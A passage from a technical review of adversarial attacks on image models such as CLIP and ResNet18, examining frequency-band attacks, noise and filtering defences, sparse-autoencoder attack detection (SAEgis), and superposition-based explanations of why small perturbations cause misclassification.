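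Those percentages are less striking than they sound, because they depend on where the low frequencies end, and Nie and colleagues don't give that boundary for this measurement. Their defence uses a filter radius of 40. If the boundary is also 40, the low frequencies make up about 10% of all frequencies in a 224-pixel image and about 4.5% in a 336-pixel one. A gradient spread evenly over all frequencies would then give nearly the reported figures. An even spread would not show that CLIP has a special weakness at high frequencies. It would still matter, because most of the energy of a natural photograph is in the low frequencies, so a model that responded equally to all frequencies would give fine detail far more influence than its strength in photographs suggests.

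In a second, more direct measurement, they restricted an attack to one frequency band at a time and used PGD to move the embedding as far as possible. The embedding moved little in the lowest band (0 to 30), especially at limits below 4/255, and much further in the higher bands at the same limit. A low-frequency attack needed a limit of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency one did at 2/255, and it left conspicuous wavy marks on the picture. The difference may be partly due to band size, since the lowest band contains only about 6% of the image's frequency components and so allows far fewer patterns.

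They also offer a theoretical argument, which is less convincing. Let P be the operation that removes low frequencies and J the matrix that gives the rate at which the embedding changes with each pixel value. Suppose we penalise an image for having a different embedding from its filtered copy. The gradient that reduces this penalty has an overlap with the perturbation δ of approximately

−‖ J P δ ‖²

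This is negative, so the penalty opposes the attack. But because it is minus a squared length, it is negative for any δ that affects the embedding, including random noise. The argument shows that keeping to low frequencies hinders a high-frequency attack, but it assumes that effective attacks are high-frequency.

Adding noise can also undo an attack. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to attacked images and measured how far CLIP's embedding moved. Weak noise, with a standard deviation of 2% of the pixel range, could leave an attacked embedding deceptively stable, while noise of 5% dislodged it. Their defence averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies and moves the original embedding past that average. With this defence, CLIP correctly classified between 58% and 61% of images over 12 datasets under PGD attacks with limits from 1/255 to 16/255, compared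 with 65% of clean images. The attacks were made without knowledge of the defence, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

Weak noise disturbs the fine, high-frequency detail of an attacked image without undoing the attack. Strong noise does undo it, perhaps by masking the same fine pattern that a filter removes, or perhaps for reasons that have little to do with frequency. For example, the attack may have put the image in a small region that any large change would move it out of. The noise added energy at every frequency, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

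### Attacks made of broad patterns

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) showed that an attacker can fool image models without changing fine detail, by altering only the low frequencies. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) then asked whether such attacks benefit from the low frequencies themselves or just from having fewer patterns to search.

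Researchers split each perturbation into waves with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and limited the attack to one set of waves at a time. The sets held the lowest, middle or highest frequencies, or a random selection. They attacked convolutional networks with 1,000 test images and a perturbation limit of 16/255 for untargeted attacks. The low-frequency sets gave the most successful attacks every time. Since every set had the same number of waves, the smaller search space does not explain this result.

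An unrestricted attack still did better than any frequency-restricted attack against an ordinarily trained network. Low-frequency attacks did better than unrestricted ones only against defended networks, most of which had been trained on attacked images. These networks resisted unrestricted attacks fairly well but were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended networks. The winning defence from a 2017 competition cleaned each image before passing it to such a network, but the cleaning gave no extra protection against low-frequency attacks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on attacked images may rarely produce low-frequency examples, so the network never learns to resist them.

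Much of the apparent conflict between this result and those on CLIP, where the lowest band was the weakest, comes from differences in frequency range and perturbation limit. One of the main settings of Sharma and colleagues allows waves as short as about 4.7 pixels, while the lowest band in the CLIP experiments includes only waves of about 7.5 pixels or longer. The limit of 16/255 is also the one at which Nie and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP become effective, and both groups found the attacks visible at that size. Sharma and colleagues did not test CLIP or any other vision transformer, so it remains open whether low frequencies would also be the most effective on these models if every band had the same number of waves.

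The low-frequency images still count as adversarial examples, since a person notices the waves but names the object correctly. They show that a perturbation can cause an error without adding any fine texture. Nie and colleagues tested a more extreme case, an attack that only adjusts the colours of the whole picture, using one optimised curve for each colour channel. It reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 2.2%, and their frequency-based defence raised it to just 3.7%. The attack is not limited to a small ε, so it falls outside the usual definition, but a general theory of CLIP's errors based on texture would not cover it.

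### Texture bias

The idea that image models rely on texture is older than these experiments. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant". This suggested, but did not show, that adversarial perturbations exploit the same reliance on texture by adding small amounts of it that people don't notice.

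Later work complicates this for the models discussed here. Naseer and colleagues found in 2021 that vision transformers depend much less on local texture than convolutional networks do. Nie and colleagues cite that study and say that CLIP also has a strong shape bias, which they attribute to its large-scale training. This bias would explain why blurring ordinary photographs changes their CLIP embeddings so little.

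CLIP is nevertheless easy to attack. The cat with elephant skin tests whether a model follows shape or texture when both are clearly visible. An attack depends on how much the model's answer changes when someone adds a faint pattern, possibly one that no photograph contains. A model can recognise nearly every photograph by shape and still react sharply to such a pattern. So a texture bias is not needed to explain why fine detail matters in attacks on CLIP, and a shape bias does not protect against these attacks.

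### Detecting attacks from early features

None of the experiments so far examined dictionary features. The most detailed study of them at different depths is *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, which presents a detector called SAEgis. SAEgis works on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures and has its own image encoder rather than CLIP's. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder at each of nine positions across the image encoder, the language model, and the projection layer that connects the two. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, and a TopK rule keeps 64 of them active on each token.

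To find the features that respond to attacks, SAEgis takes the feature score given earlier, which combines strength and spread, and compares its averages:

attack scoreⱼ = (mean scoreⱼ on attacked images) − (mean scoreⱼ on clean images)

SAEgis detects attacks using the 256 features with the highest attack scores. For a new image, it counts how many of these features are active on each image token and averages the counts. It flags the image as attacked if the average is above a threshold, which is set so that 2% of a separate set of clean images exceed it. Setting the threshold therefore requires no attacked images. Every token has exactly 64 active features, so a higher count means that more of the 256 have replaced other features.

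The researchers used three attacks. SSA-CWA is the oldest, and M-Attack and FOA-Attack are newer, stronger and similar to each other. All three build the perturbation on other models, including CLIP, and rely on it to transfer to the model under attack. These perturbations can be much larger than the faintest ones in the CLIP experiments, as M-Attack's default limit is 16/255. The images came from three sets: NIPS17, from a 2017 attack competition; LLaVA, another collection of everyday pictures; and a medical set. For each set, SAEgis used 800 clean and 100 attacked images to choose features, 100 clean images to set the threshold, and 100 of each kind for the test.

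In the most revealing test, SAEgis selected features using SSA-CWA attacks and then used them to detect M-Attack. The table gives the recall, the share of attacked images that SAEgis flagged. The last column gives recall at the projection layer when SAEgis selected the features using M-Attack instead.

| Test images | First vision block, chosen on SSA-CWA | Projection layer, chosen on SSA-CWA | Projection layer, chosen on M-Attack |
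|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | 91% | 35% | 95% |
| LLaVA | 98% | 58% | 86% |
| Medical | 83% | 30% | 79% |

Each test used 100 attacked images, so chance alone could shift a recall by 5 to 10 percentage points. The gap between the first two columns is far larger. On the medical images, features from vision block 10, which lies between the positions in those two columns, caught 56% of the attacked images. Results for FOA-Attack were nearly the same as for M-Attack.

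The last column shows that M-Attack still changes features recognisably at the projection layer, which rules out the simplest explanation, that attacks become invisible deeper in the model. These features are mostly not the ones that SSA-CWA changes. The lists of 256 features for the NIPS17 images show the same trend. At the first vision block, all three attacks share many features, and the lists for M-Attack and FOA-Attack are almost identical. Deeper in the model, SSA-CWA gradually shares fewer features with the other two, while M-Attack and FOA-Attack still share most of theirs.

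It is less clear how much of this comes from the dictionary. The researchers built a second detector that compares each image's raw activations with the averages for clean and attacked images. When trained on SSA-CWA, it caught only 4% of M-Attack images on NIPS17 at the projection layer, which suggests that the two attacks move the activations differently there. But on the medical images it caught 88%, compared with 30% for the dictionary features, so in that case the two attacks shared something that the 256 features did not capture.

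In another experiment, recall became stable only when at least 128 features were selected. The paper concludes that an attack usually shows up in many features together, not in isolated ones. That fits the idea of many small changes better than that of a few features for the target class. But the experiment used the projection layer, so it gives no information about the early layers, and the number partly reflects the method. SAEgis counts every selected feature equally, however strong its response, so it needs many features before their individual fluctuations average out. The attack itself may depend on far fewer than 128.

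The attack changed which features were active, while the reconstruction error was nearly the same for clean and attacked images. This makes it more important to know what those features represent.

### Are they texture features?

To explain the results, the researchers hypothesize that perturbations disturb textures, edges and other low-level patterns in much the same way whatever the attack, while each attack has its own effect on the overall meaning of the image. They did not label the 256 features, at the first vision block or anywhere else. Some may respond to fur or fabric in ordinary photographs, and others to compression marks, sensor noise or patterns a person couldn't name.

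The test also left out images with random noise. Every image was either clean or attacked, so a feature that responds to any fine grain would have done well. This matters because, in the CLIP results, noise of 4/255 adds plenty of grain but barely moves the embedding. If the early features of SAEgis are general grain detectors, they detect that an image has been tampered with but not what makes the attack effective.

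A feature that signals an attack need not cause the error. SAEgis selects features by how much they change and does not test whether suppressing them restores the model's description of the picture. The pattern across depth gives some reason to doubt that the shared early features cause the error. The language model receives the image only through the projection layer, so whatever causes a wrong description has to pass through it, and SSA-CWA and M-Attack have less in common there than in the early layers. The early features they share could be a by-product of changing pixels at all. The shared early changes could also be essential, with later layers turning them into different errors depending on small differences between the attacks. Only an intervention could distinguish these explanations.

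CLIP's text encoder provides a rough way to describe the change in words. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how similar CLIP's image embeddings are to ten sentences, including "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image with high-frequency noise". The pattern of similarities differed between attacked and clean images, clearly enough to detect most of the seven attacks they tried. Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding "texture" in CLIP's response to an attack.

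This result does not identify a texture feature. The sentences describe only the final embedding, not the early layers. The perturbations were made to fool four other classifiers, so CLIP's response to them may differ from its response to perturbations that fool CLIP itself. Krakover and colleagues also report that another sentence with a similar meaning separated the images poorly. If the embedding had simply moved towards the idea of texture, the exact wording should not have mattered so much.

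A fine pattern in the pixels also need not activate a texture feature in the model. The patch embedding turns both a fine pattern inside a patch and gentle shading across it into directions in the same 768-dimensional space, and the next layer can combine them in any way it has learned. A high-frequency perturbation may therefore activate a feature for grass, a dog's nose or the colour yellow, if the filters map it to that feature's direction. Conversely, a texture feature may become active in a later layer because of a change elsewhere in the picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced dictionary features in CLIP back to the patches that cause them to activate. These were often not the patches where the features were most active, because attention mixes information from the whole image. One feature seemed to detect an open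 mouth but also needed eyes and a nose, as in a roaring face, so a label based only on where a feature is active can be wrong even for ordinary photographs.

Settling the question would require labeling the early features on ordinary images and then tracking them through an attack. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that does this. Stevinson and colleagues come closest, but they counted features without labeling them. In their splice test at layer 2, CLIP classified only 2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 99% of the originals. If the splice covered the patch tokens, the cause of the error is somewhere in that layer's dictionary, whatever its features represent.

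Researchers could also sharpen the comparison with noise by scrambling each perturbation so that it keeps its strength at every frequency but loses its spatial arrangement. Features that respond to fine grain in general should react about equally to both versions. Any early features that help cause the error should react more to the original, and suppressing them should restore the correct answer.

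## How many small changes add up to a wrong answer

However an attack enters the early layers, the disturbance must become evidence for the wrong class. Interference could cause this if many incidental features each push the readout of a "gibbon" feature slightly in the same direction. Arithmetically, these small pushes can add up to a wrong answer, and small networks with known features behave much as the arithmetic predicts. The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. In a model such as CLIP, a dictionary may also fail to distinguish many small pushes from one large one.

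### The arithmetic of interference

Suppose a layer's activation is a sum of feature directions, z = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, scaled to length one. These are the features the model itself uses, which a dictionary may or may not have found. A later layer reads feature t by taking the dot product of z with vₜ:

readoutₜ = aₜ + Σ (vᵢ · vₜ) aᵢ

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum over all the other features is the interference, which would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other.

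A model can suppress interference by subtracting a threshold from the readout and setting negative results to zero. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* explains that this works as long as the total interference stays small, but that an attacker can choose activations that make it too large.

Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 0.3, and 400 other features each overlap with it by 0.05 (an angle of about 87 degrees). If an ordinary image activates five of the 400 at 1.0 each, they add 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the readout, and the target feature stays off. If instead none of them is active and an attack raises all 400 by 0.02, each adds only 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, but together they add 0.4. This exceeds the threshold, so the target feature activates at 0.1, even though nothing in the image resembles it.

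If the same 400 features each moved up or down by 0.02 at random, their effects would mostly cancel, as the effects of pixel noise do, and the readout would typically change by about 0.02.

The attack is also smaller than the ordinary activity in Euclidean length. The 400 small changes have a combined length of 0.4, while the five active features have a combined length of √5, or about 2.2. Interference depends on the sum of the changes, but Euclidean length depends on the sum of their squares, so many tiny changes produce more interference than a few large ones with the same combined length.

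An efficient attack might put much of its effort into incidental features instead of simply raising the target feature. Suppose an attacker can set every feature separately. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.4, raising either the target feature alone or only the 400 others adds 0.4 to the readout. The best attack raises all 401 and adds about 0.57. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02, raising the target feature alone adds 0.02, while raising the others adds 0.4, twenty times as much. Real limits apply to pixels, so the actual advantage of using incidental features depends on how easily pixel changes can move each feature.

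The attacker's advantage grows as more features share the same dimensions. If n feature directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, the best ℓ2 attack moves one readout √(n/m) times as far as it could without overlap. PatchSAE has 64 dictionary features per dimension, which would give a factor of 8 if each were a real feature of CLIP and the directions were evenly spread, but neither assumption is known to be true.

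The effect can also build up over several layers. Once interference activates a feature that should be off, the next layer processes it like any other input, and the attack can exploit the overlaps there too. This would help explain why perturbations look patternless, since the features involved share only their overlap with the directions the attack targets.

Elhage and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2022. In their toy networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, but they were reluctant to guess how much of the vulnerability of practical models superposition explains.

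### Mixtures left behind by training

A network can be just as vulnerable without any crowding. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analysed a case with as many dimensions as features, where the feature directions are all at right angles to each other. Each input combines about k of the d features, plus noise. The label depends on a weighted sum of all d features, with weights of about equal size. A two-layer ReLU network learns to predict the label by gradient descent.

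They proved that many of the trained neurons have weights of roughly this form:

w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) Σ cᵢMᵢ

Mⱼ is the direction of the one feature the neuron has learned to detect. The sum runs over all the other features, and cᵢ is the weight of feature i in the label. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a dense mixture because it contains a small amount of every other feature.

An ordinary input hardly affects the mixture because it contains so few features. Ignoring constant factors, such an input of length one moves the mixture's part of the readout by about k/d. A perturbation of the same length that includes a little of every feature moves it by about k/√d, which is √d times as much, or 100 times as much with 10,000 features.

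The mixture comes from gradient descent. Each training step moves a neuron towards whatever correlates with the label on average, and the combination of all the features always correlates with it a little. A trace of that combination builds up, even in neurons that start as pure detectors. Ordinary inputs barely activate this trace, so training on them doesn't remove it. The proof holds even with unlimited data.

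Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, removes the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li proved this for their two-layer network and found signs of it in larger ones. A ResNet-34 trained normally on small photographs classified over 80% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. After adversarial training, it correctly classified over 65% of clean images and 42% of attacked ones. Yet most of its weight vectors had changed little, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8 or more to their earlier values. The perturbations that fooled the network changed from dense patterns to ones that looked more like parts of real images.

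The readout equation has the same form in this account as in superposition, but the small coefficients have a different cause. In superposition, they arise because the feature directions overlap. In this account, the directions are orthogonal, but the neuron also has small weights on features irrelevant to its task. The efficient attack changes many features slightly in both cases, so counting changed features cannot distinguish them. Adding dimensions should reduce the overlap in superposition, but it would not remove the irrelevant features from the neuron's weights.

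### Predicting an attack in a small network

Stevinson and colleagues ran the most direct test of interference, in the same paper as their CLIP tests. The paper's first version was titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

The toy network receives k groups of numbers, one group per class, and must identify the group with the largest sum. A linear encoder W compresses the numbers into m dimensions, where m < k, and a linear decoder turns the result into one score per class. Recomputing the sums gives the right answer after any change to the input, so an attack counts as adversarial only if it changes the network's answer but not the right answer.

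Write wₜ and wₛ for the decoder's weight vectors for the target and source classes. The class margin is (wₜ − wₛ) · Wx, so a perturbation δ changes it by

(wₜ − wₛ) · Wδ = δ · Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

For vectors of fixed length, a dot product is largest when the two are parallel. The best perturbation of ℓ2 length ε is therefore

δ = ε Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ) / ‖Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)‖

This is the paper's Proposition 1 and its proof. It means that the attack changes a single input i in proportion to vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ), where vᵢ is the input's direction in the compressed space. This product is the input's overlap with the target minus its overlap with the source.

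The attack changes an input that belongs to neither class only if that input's overlaps with the source and target classes differ. Suppose the source class points right on a flat sheet and the target class points up. A third class halfway between them overlaps equally with both, so the attack doesn't change its inputs. If the third class instead points diagonally down and to the right, the attack lowers its inputs by 1.4 times as much as it changes those of the source or target class.

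The formula also gives the share of the rise in the margin that comes from incidental inputs. If the class directions are spread evenly and the source and target directions are at right angles, the inputs of those two classes supply m/k of the rise. With 90 classes (k) in 30 dimensions (m), that is one third, and the inputs of the other 88 classes supply the rest.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was about zero for random perturbations.

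We should expect this agreement whether or not the classes overlap, because in a linear network Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ) is the gradient of the margin, and PGD follows gradients. An independent replication in 2026 supports this. Its cosine similarities were 1.00 for all three sizes, probably because it let PGD keep improving each attack, while the original experiment stopped at the first wrong answer. The replication also found a close match in networks where the classes didn't overlap, even though the attacks there failed.

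Attacks that don't use gradients provide a better test. One of them, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. In the network with 90 classes, its perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the prediction. Some similarity is inevitable, since any successful attack has to raise the margin, but in the replication, random perturbations that happened to succeed scored only 0.21 in a network of that size. However, the two figures come from different experiments.

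### What crowding does to robustness

The evidence for interference as a cause comes from experiments in which researchers change the amount of crowding. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the toy network still classified correctly under attack.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
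| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Accuracy falls steeply down every column. The number of classes also rises, which makes the task harder, but this can't be the main reason for the drop. Under attack, the original network got 87.2% right with 10 classes in 5 dimensions, but only 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions. In the replication, the figures were 70.5% and 18.7%.

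The numbers differ partly because the replication trained its networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which seems to have made the two-dimensional networks more robust. It also used a stronger attack, with larger steps and five random starting points. The paper describes those starting points, but its released code leaves them out. The paper concludes that extra dimensions help even when the crowding stays the same, but in the replication, five dimensions were clearly better than two only at four classes per dimension.

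Interference also predicts when an attack on one network will fool another. The best perturbation depends only on dot products between directions, which don't change if all the directions rotate together. So two networks whose class arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attack.

To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When features occurred independently, the networks arranged their classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours tended to occur together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. (The first version of the paper gave 18%, 32% and 94%.)

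The replication produced the same order but different magnitudes. According to the paper, data shape the arrangement because features that often occur together move apart to avoid interference. But in the replication, this happened only when the network had spare capacity. In networks with less capacity, these features collapsed onto a shared direction.

Crowding is enough to make these networks vulnerable, but it isn't necessary, so a successful attack is not in itself evidence of superposition. In the first version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues also trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. The network learned to use sine and cosine features at right angles to one another, yet perturbations made of waves at the same frequencies still fooled it. On the example they tested, a perturbation built by hand from this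 understanding needed a length of 0.22, not much more than the 0.17 PGD needed.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

To get closer to practical models, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They inserted a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the output. For the classes that were neither source nor target, they then measured how well the attack's effect in the bottleneck matched its profile at the input.

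| Bottleneck width | Correlation of the two profiles | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with blur, weather and similar damage | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The overlaps between classes are a good predictor of how an attack affects the classes it isn't aimed at when the bottleneck is narrow, but they predict very little when it has one dimension per class. The correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened in two other designs, from 0.80 to 0.33 in a ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 in an MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the transformer's bottleneck widened from 20 to 100 dimensions.

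The bottleneck is artificial, but ordinary training settings can have a similar effect. In networks without a forced bottleneck, as weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the average number of dimensions in use fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The accuracies under attack, in the last column of the table, are a problem for the theory. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions removes most of the crowding between classes, but accuracy under attack rises only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues interpret this small change as evidence against a rival explanation, that narrow networks are fragile simply because they have less capacity. Low capacity should reduce accuracy both under attack and on blurred or otherwise damaged images, but only accuracy on damaged images changes with the width of the bottleneck.

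That does count against the rival explanation, but it counts at least as much against crowding in the bottleneck. If overlaps between the classes made the network vulnerable, removing most of them should have helped. The widest network keeps 15% of its clean-image accuracy under attack, slightly less than the 20% the narrowest keeps. The first version of the paper reported the opposite trend, but in those experiments the researchers added bottlenecks to a transformer they had already trained and kept it frozen. In the later experiments they trained the two parts together.

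Three explanations could reconcile this with the theory, though the experiment directly supports none of them. The attack may be so strong that every network performs about as badly as it can, in which case a weaker attack might reveal differences between them. The crowding that matters may also be in earlier layers, where the bottleneck doesn't relieve it. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so removing one may only expose the next. The experiment shows that crowding influences which perturbation an attack finds, but not that crowding is why an image classifier can be attacked.

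Adversarial training provides another test, since a network that resists attacks should have less interference. In toy networks, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* found that adversarial training reduced superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which estimates superposition from the activity of sparse autoencoders, found that robustness doesn't always come with less superposition. Adversarial training reduces superposition when the task is hard for the size of the network, but when the task is simple, the network can expand its set of features instead.

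Some overlap between classes is unavoidable in CLIP. The image embedding comes from 768 numbers, so the directions for a thousand ImageNet classes can't all be at right angles. But that is only about 1.3 classes per dimension, which is mild crowding compared with the toy networks. If crowding matters in CLIP, it probably matters more in the earlier layers, which have far more features. Nobody has a list of the true features in those layers to put into the formula.

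### One shift, two descriptions

A sparse autoencoder is meant to supply that list, but it receives only the activation vector, and different sets of feature changes can produce the same vector.

Suppose the target feature points straight up in a two-dimensional space, and two incidental features point up at 45 degrees, one to the left and one to the right. Raising both incidental features by 1 moves the activation straight up by 1.41, and so does raising the target feature by 1.41. It is therefore impossible to tell from the activation which features the attack changed.

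The earlier example with 400 features can work the same way. Suppose the features form 200 such pairs, with each feature nearly at right angles to the target and the sideways parts cancelling. Raising all 400 by 0.02 then moves the activation by exactly 0.4 along the target direction. An autoencoder can represent this shift with 400 active features or with one. Its sparsity penalty is proportional to the total activation, which is 400 × 0.02 = 8 with 400 features and 0.4 with one, so training strongly favours using one. A TopK dictionary that keeps 64 features can't represent the shift with 400.

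The sideways parts are unlikely to cancel perfectly. If they are all at right angles to one another, they add up to a remainder about 0.4 long, as large as the shift along the target. Including one of the 400 features in the description would reduce the squared reconstruction error by only about 0.0004, for an added activation of 0.02. Including the target feature reduces it by up to 0.16, for an added activation of 0.4, which is 20 times as much reduction per unit of activation. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the best description contains only the target feature and leaves the remainder in the reconstruction error.

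A rise in the reconstruction error would then be a clue, though the SAEgis researchers found almost none in the model they tested.

Conversely, a long list of small changes might be a poor description of one large change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* points out that when features are densely packed, an autoencoder will sometimes represent one strongly active feature as several others, or leave out weak activations.

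The order of the layers adds to the ambiguity. In the example, the 400 small changes bring the readout to 0.4, the threshold subtracts 0.3, and the model passes on a target feature with an activation of 0.1. The feature really is active from then on, so a dictionary for the next layer would be correct to report "gibbon", but it wouldn't show the researcher that 400 unrelated features had caused the activation. A dictionary for the previous layer might also report "gibbon", but only because one feature is a shorter description than 400.

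When a gibbon feature activates on an attacked panda image, it may reflect a pattern the model learned from photographs of gibbons, or only a sum of unrelated overlaps. To tell which, researchers need information beyond that single activation vector, starting with which features changed in earlier layers.

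## How many dictionary features an attack changes

If an attack slightly raises hundreds of incidental features, attacked images should activate more dictionary features than clean ones. Two studies have compared these counts. One found that the number of active features in ResNet18 rose steeply late in the network, but only under one of the two attacks. The other, on CLIP, also included images with random noise, but it presents the counts as exploratory charts and doesn't conclude whether they rise or fall.

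### Counts in ResNet18

According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, an attack can switch a feature on through interference, and that feature can then help switch on others in later layers. The number of active features (L0) should therefore rise under attack. The researchers had seen this in toy networks, where they knew every feature. Clean inputs activated a few features that hardly overlapped, while attacked inputs activated many overlapping ones. In adversarially trained networks, attacked inputs activated about as few features as clean ones.

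To look for the same pattern in an image classifier, they trained sparse autoencoders at several depths of a ResNet18, with eight dictionary features per channel. They counted active features on 100,000 images per condition. The table gives the average L0 and the change from clean images.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 (+28%) | 40.4 (+12%) |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 (+29%) | 42.1 (+28%) |
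| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 (+10%) | 75.9 (+23%) |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 (+3%) | 101.5 (+39%) |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 (+2%) | 351.4 (+179%) |

These counts must come from ReLU dictionaries, because the study's TopK dictionaries keep at most 32 features active. With so many images, none of the differences is due to chance, but they vary greatly in size. Judging from the standard errors, the stage 4 count on clean images typically varies by about 21 features from one image to the next. PGD adds 225 features, about ten times that variation, and FGSM adds two.

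In September 2025 the researchers fixed a bug in their plotting code that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. The paper's text still gives increases of two to four times late in the network, which apparently predate the fix, but the largest increase in the table is 2.8 times.

The size of the dictionaries is also unclear. The paper lists widths of 256 to 2,048 channels for the four stages, which match the larger ResNet-50. A standard ResNet18 has 64 to 512. The last dictionary therefore has either 16,384 or 4,096 features, and 351 active features are either 2% or 9% of the total. This doesn't affect the comparison between clean and attacked images, but it makes the counts hard to compare with those from other models.

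### One gradient step or many

FGSM activates more features than PGD at the first convolution. Deeper in the network PGD activates more, and by stage 4 FGSM barely changes the count. The paper doesn't specify whether both attacks had the same limit ε. If they did, FGSM changed the image more, because it moves every pixel value by the full ε while PGD can leave some values short of it. That would explain the difference at the first convolution.

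The study has no random-noise condition, but FGSM is a partial substitute. It adds a fine pattern across the whole image, which raises the count in the early layers, but the count is nearly normal by the end of the network. The late increase under PGD therefore depends on something that many gradient steps produce and a single step does not, rather than on fine pixel patterns in general. The early increases are less informative because both attacks produce them and random noise might too.

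The same gap casts some doubt on the idea that extra features cause the error. A single FGSM step fools undefended ImageNet networks on many images. If it did so here, the network made those mistakes with only two more active features in stage 4 than on a clean image. But the paper doesn't report how often either attack succeeded. If FGSM mostly failed, the number of active features would have tracked attack success quite closely. Counting active features separately for the images that fooled the network and those that didn't would show which explanation is right.

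The count can also stay the same when all the active features change. An attack that turned off every panda feature and turned on as many gibbon features would leave L0 at 126. FGSM may have done something like this, but the study doesn't measure the overlap between the clean and attacked lists, which would show whether it did.

A PGD attack with a fixed number of steps often continues after the model's answer has changed, because the loss keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in the wrong class. Some of the 225 extra features may appear only during those later steps, in which case they did not cause the original mistake. Researchers could check this by recording L0 at every step and noting when the answer changes.

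### Other reasons for a higher count

A photograph of a panda beside a gibbon would activate features of both animals. An adversarial image of a panda might do the same, with gibbon features added and panda features still partly active. L0, the number of active features, would then rise even if the attack activated no incidental features.

A simple blend of two images' activations can raise the number of active features only so far. The encoder computes a weighted sum for each feature and keeps it only if it is positive. At any point on the line between the two activations, that sum is a weighted average of its values for the two images, so it can be positive only if at least one of those values is. A feature that is active on the blend must therefore be active on at least one of the originals. Two ordinary images with 126 active features each give a blend with at most 252, well below PGD's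 average of 351.

A typical PGD image at stage 4 is therefore not just a blend of two typical images. In the earlier layers, every attacked count is less than twice the clean one, so blending could explain those increases. The twofold limit also doesn't apply if the attack pushes the activation beyond anything a photograph of a gibbon produces.

A general response to unusual input is harder to rule out. Suppose a feature activates only when its readout exceeds 0.3, and an ordinary image gives it a readout of 0.2. An attack that doubled the length of the activation vector without changing its direction would raise the readout to 0.4 and activate the feature, along with every other feature just below its threshold. L0 could rise sharply, and the network's answer might not change.

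A useful control would be to run PGD in reverse, lowering the loss so that the network becomes more confident in the correct class. The perturbation would be optimised like an attack and could be just as large, but it would cause no error. If L0 rose as much as it does under attack, the extra features would have little to do with the mistake. If L0 stayed near 126, the rise under attack would be much less likely to be a general response to optimised patterns.

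### Weak features and split features

L0 counts a barely active feature as much as a very active one. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses a measure that takes strength into account. Let pⱼ be feature j's share of the total activation of all features. The number of effective features is

F = exp( −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ )

F equals the number of active features when they all have equal shares, and it falls as the shares become more unequal. The paper computes F over a whole set of images, but it can also be computed for a single image. Suppose a clean image has 126 features with an activation of 1.0 each, and an attack adds 225 features with an activation of 0.05 each. L0 rises from 126 to 351, but F rises only to about 175. If the new features also had activations of 1.0, F would be 351.

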